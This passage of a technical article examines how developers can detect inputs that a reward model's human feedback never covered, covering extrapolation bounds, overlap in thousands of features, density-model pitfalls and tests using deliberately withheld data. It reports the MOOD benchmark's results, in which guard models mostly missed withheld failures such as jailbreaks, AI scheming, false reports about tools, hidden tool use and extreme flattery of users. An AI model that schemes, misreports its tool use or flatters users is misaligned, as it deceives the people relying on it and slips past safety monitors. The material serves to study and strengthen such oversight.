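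Khan and colleagues show that assuming only monotonicity gives a linear program in which, as before, uncovered inputs do not tighten each other's bounds. This no longer holds when monotonicity is combined with a smoothness limit, so finding the sharp bounds can require a numerical solver.

Linearity is much stronger. It extends the fitted weights exactly to any accuracy or length, with no uncertainty apart from sampling error, but leaves the weight on flattery completely open. The next table shows what different assumptions imply for the accurate plain response and the flattering one, taking the weights on accuracy and length as known:

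| Assumption about flattery | Share preferring the accurate response |
|---|---|
| None, apart from linearity | 0% to 100% |
| Its weight is between −2 and 2 | 20% to 93% |
| It never makes a response more attractive | 65% to 100% |
| Both of the last two | 65% to 93% |
| It has no effect | 65% |

We can't tell from the judged data whether people like flattery. The third assumption determines which response most people prefer, but only because it assumes an answer to that question.

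Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, take the limits on the slope from the data. They assume that in every direction, the slope outside the data stays between the smallest and largest slopes inside it. Suppose people judged accuracy advantages up to 0.5, the reward difference at 0.5 is 1.5, and the slope in the judged range varies between 2 and 4. At an advantage of 0.9, the difference is between 1.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.3 and 1.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.1, which means a 91% to 96% chance that people prefer the more accurate answer. A Lipschitz limit of L = 4 would give −0.1 to 3.1, because it also allows the difference to fall as the advantage grows. If the slope were 3 throughout the judged range, Pfister and Bühlmann's two limits would meet at 2.7, as in linear extrapolation.

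This is an advantage over assuming linearity from the start. Pfister and Bühlmann ran two simulations in which a straight line fitted the data about equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30. The line predicted well outside the data only in the simulation where the true relationship was linear. Their bounds were narrow in that simulation and wide in the other.

The width of the bounds also works as a score for single inputs. Pfister and Bühlmann divide the width by the typical size of the noise in the outcomes, so a score above 1 means extrapolation may add more error than the noise does. They tested this score on simulated inputs, half of which were outside the data. When they sorted the inputs by distance to the nearest data point, errors stayed low only for the 50% inside the data. Sorting by the new score kept errors low for about 75%, because distant inputs also scored low if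 the assumption still determined their values.

Pfister and Bühlmann also predicted the leaf mass of trees from the size of their crowns and the age of abalone, a shellfish, from body measurements. When they held out a range of sizes, standard intervals meant to contain 80% of outcomes sometimes contained far fewer. The extrapolation-aware intervals did not fall short, but they were somewhat too wide. These results are encouraging, but Pfister and Bühlmann acknowledge that nobody can check the assumption from the data when the extrapolation is real.

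The approach cannot bound the reward for flattery, because the judged pairs provide no slope in that direction. Suppose a developer instead took the slopes from the fitted reward model, whose weight on flattery was still 2, as inherited from the base model. The smallest and largest slopes would both be 2, so the bounds would shrink to a single prediction that 20% of people prefer the accurate response. This would look like strong evidence, although no human judgment had influenced it. Before using slopes from the data, the developer therefore needs to check that the judged pairs differ in every feature that separates the new responses.

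## Why these methods weaken when inputs have thousands of features

With three features, a developer can easily see whether the judged pairs differ in flattery. An embedding may have 4,096 features, and texts from two policies can differ slightly in most of them. These small differences can add up until almost every target input looks unlike the judged data, and the few differences that matter no longer stand out.

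### How small differences add up

Suppose each response has many independent yes-or-no features, and each feature is present in 50% of judged responses and 55% of target responses. One feature says little about where a response came from, but a classifier can count them all:

| Number of features | Best possible accuracy with equal samples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 94% |
| 4,096 | 99.9% |

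In the bottom row, judged responses have 2,048 of the features on average and target responses have 2,253. The standard deviation is only about 32 in each group, so the two groups barely overlap.

Yet people have judged plenty of responses with each feature. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, 10,000 judged pairs can determine every weight. If 2% of target responses also flatter the user and no judged response does, there is a real gap in the feedback, but the classifier's accuracy hardly changes because it was already 99.9%. The classifier gives the flattering responses a probability near 1, as it does for nearly all the other target responses.

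D'Amour and colleagues show that strict overlap, which keeps every propensity score between η and 1 − η, rules out this kind of accumulation. It limits how much two groups can differ in total, and the limit stays the same however many features there are. The cap of 1 − η on any classifier's accuracy is one example. Another concerns the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio among the inputs of one group. For groups of equal size,

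KL divergence ≤ (1 − 2η) × log((1 − η)/η)

With η = 0.05, the limit is 2.65. The KL divergence is a sum with one term per feature, and each term measures what that feature reveals about the group beyond what the earlier features reveal. With 4,096 features, the average term can therefore be at most 0.0006. In the example above, each feature contributes 0.005, about eight times as much.

### What a cap on the density ratio allows

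A reward model needs only an upper limit on the density ratio w(x), since surplus judged data are harmless. The argument of D'Amour and colleagues carries over. Suppose w(x) is at most B for every target input. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over the judged data. The average of w over the judged data is 1, and weighting the judged data by w turns an average over them into an average over the target inputs, so

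chi-squared divergence = (average of w² over judged inputs) − 1 = (average of w over target inputs) − 1 ≤ B − 1

This limits the difference in means. Take any weighted sum of the features, and let s be its standard deviation in the judged data. The difference between its target mean and its judged mean is the average, over the judged data, of (w − 1) times the sum's deviation from its judged mean. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

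difference in means ≤ s × √(B − 1)

With B = 20, the target mean is therefore within √19 ≈ 4.4 standard deviations of the judged mean in every direction. If the 4,096 features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the squared differences in their means add up to at most 19. The average difference is then at most √(19/4,096) ≈ 0.07, which occurs when all the differences are the same size. One feature could differ by 4.4, but only if the others did not differ at all.

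The next table compares the one-sided limits with those from strict overlap, for samples of equal size:

| Quantity | Strict overlap, η = 0.05 | Density ratio at most 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier's accuracy | At most 95% | At most 97.5% |
| KL divergence | At most 2.65 | At most 3.00 |
| Chi-squared divergence | At most 17 | At most 19 |
| Average difference in means, 4,096 uncorrelated features | At most 0.06 | At most 0.07 |

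*A First Course in Causal Inference* calls the limit on means a strong requirement for studies with many characteristics, because under that limit the characteristics cannot all have a lasting difference.

Strongly correlated features are an exception. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5, the direction in which they all rise together has a standard deviation of about 45, and the average difference in means can be as large as 3.1. Features could be correlated like this if most of them rose with response length. D'Amour and colleagues show that the exception holds only if a few directions contain a substantial share of the variance, however many features there are. It may apply to some embeddings, such as the guard-model activations that lay mostly along one line. But the limit of 4.4 standard deviations still applies in every other direction, including those in which the judged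 data hardly vary.

### Trimming can remove almost everything

A developer could respond to poor overlap by trimming the target inputs with a density ratio above B. The classifier's accuracy limits how many can remain. Let J(x) and T(x) again be the shares of the judged data and of the target inputs with features x. With equal samples, the best classifier guesses the more common source for each x and is wrong about the rarer one:

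error = ½ × Σ min(J(x), T(x))

An input survives trimming only if T(x)/J(x) ≤ B, so J(x) is at least T(x)/B. For B of 1 or more, the smaller of J(x) and T(x) is then also at least T(x)/B. Summing over the surviving inputs alone gives

error ≥ (share of target inputs kept) / (2B)

share of target inputs kept ≤ 2B × error

With the cap B set to 20 and a best possible classifier that is 99.9% accurate, at most 40 × 0.001 = 4% of target inputs survive. The limit also holds when calculated from a real classifier's long-run error, because that error can't be lower than the best classifier's. In the example with 4,096 yes-or-no features, about 0.3% survive, and less than 1% would survive even if the cap were raised from 20 to 200.

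D'Amour and colleagues prove a two-sided version. Where every propensity score is between η and 1 − η, even the best classifier is wrong at least a share η of the time, so

share of all units kept ≤ error / η

At η = 0.05 and 99.9% accuracy, at most 2% of the two groups combined remains. If accuracy approaches 100% as the number of features grows, the share that remains approaches zero for any fixed η.

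A reward model that abstained on 96% of its inputs would be of little use. In the yes-or-no example, most of those abstentions would also be unnecessary, because the judged data determine the weight of every feature except flattery.

### Convex hulls, neighbors and leverage

The convex-hull test fails with even fewer features. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the convex hull of N earlier points if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely inside if N is above it. For 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

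If inputs have 4,096 independent, normally distributed features with variance 1, a new input is about √4,096 = 64 from the center. Along the line from the center to that input, the judged inputs have a standard deviation of only 1, so the furthest of 10,000 reaches about 4. The convex hull of the judged inputs can't extend further in that direction, so the new input is about 60 outside it.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested embeddings from an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 numbers in each embedding at random, and measured how many ordinary test images were inside the hull of the training images:

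| Numbers used | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

The hull of a million ImageNet training images excluded 99% of test images from the same source when each image was represented by 30 numbers. Image classifiers do well on such test sets, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate poor performance. Used as a coverage check, the hull test would flag nearly every input. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for datasets with more features than observations, where the hull lies within a flat slice of the space and almost never contains a new point.

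*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses enlarging the hull because the original may be too conservative. But in the example with 4,096 features, the hull would have to extend by about 60 to include ordinary inputs. The enlarged hull would also include an input that differed from ordinary ones by 1 in flattery, since that difference changes the input's distance from the original hull by less than 0.01.

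Nearest-neighbor distance has a similar problem. In d dimensions, halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 2^d, so halving the typical distance to the nearest judged input takes about 2^d times as much data, or about a million times as much when d is 20. In the example with 4,096 features and 10,000 judged inputs, a new input is about 91 from a typical judged input and 87 from the nearest one, so even the nearest is hardly similar. A difference of 1 in flattery again adds less than 0.01 to the distance. Smoothness bounds use the same distances, so they rule out almost nothing here.

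Close matches can be hard to find even with far fewer than thousands of features. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* describes an attempt to match 695 patients with severe sepsis in intensive care to 812 on ordinary wards, using 44 characteristics. No match that included all the patients made the two groups of patients similar enough. The number of characteristics was only part of the reason, since many intensive-care patients were more severely ill than any patient on the wards. Every match that limited the size of the matched groups left two measures of severity out of balance.

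Leverage holds up better because it assumes a linear reward. It needs clearly more judged pairs than features, but not exponentially more. Suppose the 4,096 feature differences are independent with variance 1, no judged pair differs in flattery, and λ = 1:

| Judged pairs | Leverage of an ordinary new pair | Leverage if it also differs by 1 in flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 1.30 |
| 3,000 | 33.1 | 33.2 |

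With 4,096 features, the flattering pair stands out clearly in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, but with only 3,000 pairs, at least 1,096 directions have no data, and an ordinary new pair differs in most of them. If the differences are normally distributed, leverage varies by about 0.7 between ordinary pairs, far more than flattery adds. Including interactions between features would cause the same problem even with much larger datasets, because 4,096 features form about 8.4 million combinations of two.

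### Density models can prefer unfamiliar inputs

A density model estimates how probable an input is under its training data, as a language model does when it computes perplexity. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that several kinds of density model rated some unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. Their main model was Glow, which computes an image's density exactly.

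| Training data | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.46 | House numbers: 2.39 |
| Pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.96 | Handwritten digits: 1.83 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap of about 1.07 bits per dimension in the top row adds up to roughly 3,300 bits per image. The effect did not occur in reverse, as a model trained on house numbers did not assign the photographs a higher likelihood than the house numbers.

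In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest that the most likely inputs may be unlike any that normally occur. For example, if inputs have 4,096 independent normal features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the most likely point has every feature at zero. But samples lie about 64 units from that point, and almost none come within 60. They therefore propose checking whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, so that an unusually high likelihood can count as a warning, as well as an unusually low one. Their test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases.

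*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that these models assign higher likelihoods to simpler inputs, and that correcting for complexity greatly improved detection. The same problem can affect perplexity. A response that repeats one stock phrase 50 times has low perplexity because it is easy to predict, so a detector that flags only high perplexity would miss it. Flagging very low perplexity as well would help.

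Even a perfect model of the familiar data gives only one of the two densities in a density ratio. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which familiar values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Flagging values that have low density under the correct model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model whose mean is far below zero gives 92%, because it assigns lower density to larger values. Improving the density model can therefore make detection worse. The classifier test avoids this problem because it also uses a sample of target inputs.

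### When nothing can learn to detect the gap

These failures raise the question of whether a better detector could work with judged data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study this question for classifiers that see only familiar data during training. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as it sees more familiar data, for every permitted combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

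If every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is permitted, detection is provably not learnable, except in trivial cases. One obstacle is that some inputs could come from either distribution. The best decision about such an input depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which cannot be estimated from the familiar data.

Even if the two distributions never overlap, detection remains unlearnable for any set of candidate detectors that has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension) and meets two conditions. For each input, the set must include a detector that flags it, and some detector in the set must accept infinitely many inputs. The same sample can arise whether an input is missing by chance or because a collection rule excluded it, so the detector has to give the same answer in both cases.

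For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts of limited length meet this condition, but there are 10^5,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so no dataset could cover a useful share of them.

Stronger assumptions give more useful results. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection becomes learnable if unfamiliar inputs are more than a known distance τ from the region of familiar ones. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. The paper also proves positive results for non-overlapping distributions when the density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar data is smooth.

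A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is a strong assumption for a reward model. A policy can become slightly more flattering with each round of training, so there may be no clear gap between plain responses and flattering ones. The number of examples needed to cover the familiar region, with examples at most τ apart, also grows exponentially with the dimension.

The impossibility results apply to detectors built from the judged data alone, such as distances and perplexity thresholds, but not to the classifier test, which uses target inputs.

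### The reply that only a few dimensions matter

A common objection is that real texts do not fill all 4,096 dimensions. They may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, or only a few of their features may matter.

Nearest-neighbor methods benefit more than convex-hull methods when data lie on a low-dimensional surface. On a one-dimensional curve, doubling the data roughly halves the distance to the nearest neighbor, however many dimensions the curve winds through. But when Balestriero and colleagues sampled points from such a curve, the data needed to keep new points inside the convex hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional space, adding dimensions around it did not change the amount of data needed.

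For density ratios, D'Amour and colleagues describe two assumptions that restore overlap. The first is that only a few features affect who receives the treatment. The second is that treatment depends on a hidden variable, such as group membership, and the features carry no further information about treatment once that variable is known. Strict overlap in those few features, or in the hidden variable, then implies strict overlap in all the features.

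Suppose chemistry makes up 10% of the judged pairs and 50% of the target pairs, programming makes up the rest of both, and the same policy wrote all the responses. If judged and target pairs on the same topic are otherwise alike, the density ratio is 5 for every chemistry pair, whether the developer measures 1 feature or 4,096. But if a newer policy wrote the target responses, their style may differ from that of the judged responses in hundreds of features within both topics. The developer then has no reason to expect good overlap, because that expectation depended entirely on the pairs within each topic being alike.

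People may well care about only a few features, but the judged data may not show which ones. Li, Lu and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance on embeddings from four image classifiers. Keeping only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one set made detection worse on others. A developer who keeps only the features that best predict existing verdicts would discard flattery, because it predicts none of them.

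### When the features hide the gap

During training, a neural network can lose features that would reveal an unfamiliar input if its task doesn't require them. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then tested whether Mahalanobis distance in its embeddings could detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 54%, barely better than guessing, because the embeddings of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats.

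A reward model's embeddings can also lose information about flattery, because a penalty on large weights gradually removes any representation that the comparisons don't use. If the network drops this information completely, a flattering response and an otherwise identical plain one have the same embedding. Comparing them then gives a leverage of zero, so the gap in feedback looks like perfect coverage.

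*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which two choices of features look equally good on all the available data, but one is completely right on the target inputs and the other is completely wrong. The example uses points in a square, but it translates easily to reward models. Suppose that in every judged pair, one response is accurate and plain, the other is inaccurate and flattering, and people always prefer the accurate one. In every target pair, one response is accurate and flattering, the other is inaccurate and plain, and people would still prefer the accurate one.

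| Feature kept | Correct on judged pairs | Overlap in the kept feature | Correct on target pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | Perfect | 100% |
| Flattery | 100% | Perfect | 0% |

If the model keeps only flattery, it learns from the judged pairs that people prefer the plainer response, which is wrong for every target pair. With either feature alone, the responses in every pair differ by one unit in both datasets, so a coverage check finds no gap. A check using both features would show that no judged pair has the target combination. But a procedure that looks for features with accurate predictions and good overlap would keep only one feature, and it couldn't use the judged verdicts to decide which.

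Some training methods deliberately make the judged and target inputs hard to tell apart. Johansson and colleagues show that this can remove information needed to predict the target labels, adding an error that cannot be detected from the available data. This may help explain why Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversarial reward model did worst on mismatched cases when it had no mismatched training examples. D'Amour and colleagues recommend looking for ways to remove features that predict the treatment, as an alternative to trimming most of the sample, but only if unconfoundedness still holds without those features. Judging whether it does requires knowing what affects the outcome.

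### Information from outside the judged data

Developers can avoid this circularity when outside knowledge lets them identify a relevant property without relying on the verdicts. For example, a developer may know from research on sycophancy that flattery can affect people's choices, or know from the old policy's instructions that it never flattered. Either is a reason to rate flattery directly and include it in the coverage check, even if the reward model's embeddings don't represent it. It also helps to know that a property is irrelevant, such as whether a response uses British or American spelling.

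A separately trained representation can help if its training taught it to encode the missing property. A general language model is trained on both flattering and plain text, so its embeddings may distinguish the two even if no preference comparison does. The embeddings must come from the model before preference training, since further training on the comparisons could remove the distinction. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons would not count as separate.

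Broad training doesn't guarantee that a model's embeddings separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a simple classifier directly on the embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate the best that any method using those embeddings could do. Larger models and more varied training data improved the result only slowly. Even for the largest model, trained on images from across the internet, the AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a difficult set of unfamiliar images.

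A rich representation also brings back the original problem, because it includes thousands of harmless differences along with the few that matter. A developer can use it to find ways the target inputs differ from the judged data, then ask people with relevant knowledge which differences could change a verdict. If this narrows 4,096 features to 30 uncorrelated ones, a density ratio of at most 20 allows an average difference in means of √(19/30) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations instead of 0.07. Good overlap then becomes much more plausible, but only if the list includes everything that matters.

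## Testing a detector on gaps made on purpose

A developer who has built a detector needs to know how many gaps in coverage it catches. Holding out a random part of the judged data, the usual way to evaluate a model, can't measure this because the held-out part contains only kinds of input that people judged. For example, if no judged pair differs in flattery, no held-out pair does either. The held-out pairs do show how often the detector flags covered inputs by mistake.

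The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is just as uninformative about gaps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model can have high held-out accuracy and still fail systematically on some prompts or for a minority of raters. For example, if a reward model is right on 50% of a subgroup that makes up 2% of the data and on 75% of the remaining pairs, its overall accuracy is still 74.5%.

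*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others. A model trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, scored 79.3% on HelpSteer3's own test set but 61.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The Anthropic comparisons are harder, since a model of the same size trained on them reached only 72.6%. The HelpSteer3 model still scored about 12 points below that, a loss that HelpSteer3's test set did not reveal. Poor coverage may not explain the whole loss, because the two datasets also had different annotators and instructions.

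### Withholding part of the feedback

The remedy is to create a gap deliberately and check whether the detector finds it:

1. Choose something the judged data cover well, such as medical prompts, differences in flattery or the verdicts of physicians.
2. Remove every pair of that kind from the training data.
3. Retrain the reward model from its base model on the remaining pairs, and rebuild the detector from the same pairs.
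4. Set the detector's threshold on held-out pairs of the remaining kinds.
5. Measure the detector's recall, the share of withheld pairs it flags.

Retraining matters because a reward model that has learned from the withheld pairs may represent them differently. The base model's general training will still have included text about medicine, but general training also covers most real gaps in human feedback.

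The data to remove depends on the kind of gap. To create a gap in a topic, the developer removes all prompts about it. For a trait such as flattery, removing the pairs whose responses differ in it is enough. Keeping the pairs in which both responses flatter makes the test harder, because flattery still appears in the training data but the comparisons don't determine how much it should affect the reward.

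Removing a group of annotators may not change the texts in the data. If laypeople judged the same medical prompts as physicians, those prompts remain after the physicians' judgments are removed. A detector that uses only the texts can't detect this gap, so it also needs the annotator group as an input.

It also helps to test unusual prompts and unusual responses separately, as Lin and colleagues did when they measured the accuracy of reward models. A detector may recognize new topics well but often miss new ways of answering familiar questions.

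### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues built MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), the most thorough test of this kind for language models. It tests guard models. Existing guard models have usually had so much safety training that it is hard to find a failure their training didn't cover, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on a deliberately restricted set of 85,164 labeled conversations. A language model wrote the responses in these conversations, and another model rated how harmful they were.

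They withheld seven types of failure. Four involve unusual prompts: jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), false reports about software tools, hidden use of tools, and insecure code. The other three pair ordinary prompts with unusual responses, in which the assistant schemes, flatters the user to an extreme degree, or tries to control the user. Each test set contains between 583 and 2,203 conversations.

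To check that these failures were really missing from the training data, Feng and colleagues gave a language model a description of each type and had it search samples of the data. The descriptions matched 93% to 100% of the test conversations and 0.3% to 7.8% of the labeled training conversations. They attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the language model, but the audit can't rule out that a few of the failures were in the training data, since even 0.3% of the training set is about 255 conversations. The test conversations also overlapped with the training data in length and reading difficulty, so a detector could not easily identify the failures from either property.

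The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate for guard models built on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, alone and in combination with detectors for unfamiliar text:

| Test set | Guard model | Ensemble of five | Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | Guard model, Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
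| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 0.2% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 48.2% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 80.4% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven withheld types | 31.3% | 29.5% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

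The published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which every version caught about 91% of the time. The averages for the withheld types alone are 6 to 8 points lower. The guard model's recall therefore fell from about 91% on familiar failures to 31% on withheld ones, a drop that a test on familiar failures alone would not have shown.

The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model. Feng and colleagues explain that its members' scores were highly correlated, a weakness that also limits ensembles of reward models. Adding Mahalanobis distance helped on every withheld type. Adding perplexity as well raised the average by only 1 point and lowered recall on the three hardest types.

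No version in the table caught more than 9% of any of those three types. Li and colleagues, who studied image classifiers, explain that such failures can occur because distance-based detectors measure whether an input's features look atypical, not whether the input came from the training distribution. Recall was highest for responses that try to control the user, but this type also had the most matches in the labeled training data (7.8%), so some of that success may come from similar training examples.

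MOOD tests guard models, which are safety classifiers, so its results apply to reward models only by analogy. A guard model scores one conversation, whereas a reward model compares two responses. MOOD also measures recall using the combined scores of the guard model and the detector, so it counts failures that the guard model would have caught alone. A test of a coverage detector should count only the detector's own flags. Still, there is little reason to expect subtle gaps to be easier to detect in reward models than in guard models.

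### Harmless text that looks unfamiliar

A detector can also flag unfamiliar inputs that cause no problem. In the Swahili test by Feng and colleagues, the guard model alone flagged none of the harmless conversations. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added. Using 20 Swahili examples cut the Mahalanobis figure to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%.

The 1% false positive rate therefore holds only for familiar kinds of text. Suppose 5% of a company's harmless conversations are in Swahili and the rest are familiar. The version with Mahalanobis distance would flag 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 98.4% ≈ 5.9% of all harmless conversations, almost six times the intended rate.

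For a reward model with English-only annotators, Swahili is a real gap, while flagging something like American spelling would be a harmless false positive. The detector's score can't distinguish the two, so telling them apart requires new human judgments.

### A field test with fresh labels

A field test compares the reward model's accuracy on flagged and unflagged inputs from actual use. The developer draws 300 flagged and 300 unflagged pairs at random from these inputs and has annotators judge all 600. The annotators should have the relevant knowledge and should not know which pairs the detector flagged or how the reward model scored them.

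Suppose the reward model agrees with people on 55% of the flagged pairs and 70% of the unflagged ones. The gap is 15 points, with a standard error of

√(0.55 × 0.45/300 + 0.70 × 0.30/300) ≈ 0.039

The 95% interval is 15 ± 1.96 × 3.9 points, or about 7 to 23, so the reward model is less reliable on flagged inputs. If the detector flags 10% of target inputs, 600 pairs drawn without regard to the flag would include only about 60 flagged ones, and the interval would widen to about 2 to 28 points.

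Equal accuracy in the two groups would mean that the flag marks novelty irrelevant to the reward. The developer could then remove the feature responsible, such as spelling, from the coverage check. But 300 pairs per group are too few to establish equality. If the model matched people's choices on 70% of the pairs in each group, the true gap could still be up to about 7 points in either direction. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take about 1,800 pairs per group.

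An equal average can also hide a real problem. If the model is right on 90% of flagged pairs involving American spelling and 50% of those involving medication, and each group makes up half of the flagged pairs, the average is 70%. It is therefore worth reporting accuracy separately for each reason the detector flagged a pair, although each estimate will be less precise.

Agreement between the reward model and annotators can be low on flagged pairs even when the model is right, because people may disagree with one another. If people split 55 to 45 on every flagged pair, even a perfect model agrees with a randomly chosen annotator only 55% of the time, and two annotators agree with each other on 0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 50% of pairs. If people instead split 90 to 10, two annotators agree on 82% of pairs and a perfect model reaches 90%, so a model that reached only 55% would clearly be failing. The developer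 can tell these cases apart by having two people judge each pair independently.

A sample of 300 unflagged pairs may well include no examples of the rare gaps that the detector misses, so the developer can learn little about those gaps from it. Gaps made on purpose are more useful, because the developer can test the detector on every example that was removed.

### How these tests can mislead

A withheld gap may be too easy to detect, which often happens when the withheld pairs come from a different dataset. In the data that Le and colleagues used, preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, so a program that only counted words could tell which dataset many of them came from. Success on such a test is weak evidence that the detector would notice flattery in responses of ordinary length. Removing one kind of pair from a single dataset is a better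 test, because the withheld pairs then have the same source, annotators and formatting as the rest.

A gap can also be too easy if a similar type of problem stays in the training data. When Feng and colleagues added the conversations with hidden tool use to the training set, the guard model's recall on false reports about tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. A developer testing how a system handles an entirely new kind of problem should withhold both types together.

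An obvious gap may not harm the reward model. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) built 69 distribution shifts for testing reward models. Some were extreme changes of subject or task, and others probed for specific mistakes. The reward models generalized well across the extreme shifts. A detector that flags those shifts may be correctly identifying new inputs. But before treating a gap made by withholding data as a serious test, a developer should also check that the reward model loses accuracy on it.

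Tuning the detector on the gaps makes the results too optimistic. Suppose that at a threshold that flags 1% of covered inputs, a detector catches 90% of withheld poetry but only 20% of withheld chemistry. A lower threshold catches 70% of the chemistry but flags 15% of covered inputs. Reporting 90% and 70% would be misleading, because a detector in use has only one threshold. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) criticizes image benchmarks for setting a separate threshold for each unfamiliar dataset.

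Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed evaluating detectors with three datasets. The developer tunes the detector to separate familiar data from one unfamiliar dataset, then tests it on a different unfamiliar dataset. In more than 10,000 experiments with images, they found that the usual evaluation with two datasets gave overly optimistic results. A developer of a reward model could similarly withhold poetry and medicine from the model's training data, tune the detector on poetry, and test it on medicine.

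Detectors may not need to be tuned on gaps at all. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) found that image detectors tuned only on familiar data performed about as well as the same detectors tuned on unfamiliar examples, and sometimes better.

Less obvious choices can have the same effect as tuning. Feng and colleagues set the weight on the Mahalanobis distance without using any withheld data, but their reported comparison of six ways to extract the activations for that distance uses the withheld test sets. The version they adopted had an average recall of 44.8%, while the other five had 39.3% to 40.6%. The advantage may be real, but 44.8% is probably a somewhat optimistic estimate for new types of failure.

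Counting contested inputs as gaps can favor the wrong detector. Suppose a test set contains 100 withheld pairs and 100 contested pairs, on which people split evenly. A detector based on low confidence flags 10 of the withheld pairs and 90 of the contested ones, for an apparent recall of 50%. A detector based on leverage flags 80 of the withheld pairs and 1 of the contested ones, for about 40%. The first detector scores higher even though it misses 90 of the 100 real gaps.

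A developer can easily make this mistake by using the reward model's errors as a substitute for gaps. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) set thresholds for an image classifier using familiar images that the classifier had misclassified. This worked acceptably there, though usually less well than using real unfamiliar images. Many of a reward model's errors on familiar pairs occur because people disagree about which response is better, so a threshold chosen this way would mainly separate clear pairs from contested ones.

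### A gap that nobody planned

Developers can withhold only the kinds of input they think of, so a gap can appear even after a reward model has passed a careful test. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) tested a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response, on 224 science and mathematics questions from exams released after its pretraining data had been compiled. The model was better at choosing among 100 solutions than a reward model trained only on final outcomes, and better than taking the most common answer, but the solutions were of the same kind as those it was trained on.

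Reasoning models then changed what solutions look like, because they write long passages of reasoning in which they try several approaches, go back and correct themselves. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested a different process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, on the outputs of three reasoning models and four standard mathematics models. At each step, the language model wrote five continuations, and the system kept the one with the highest reward.

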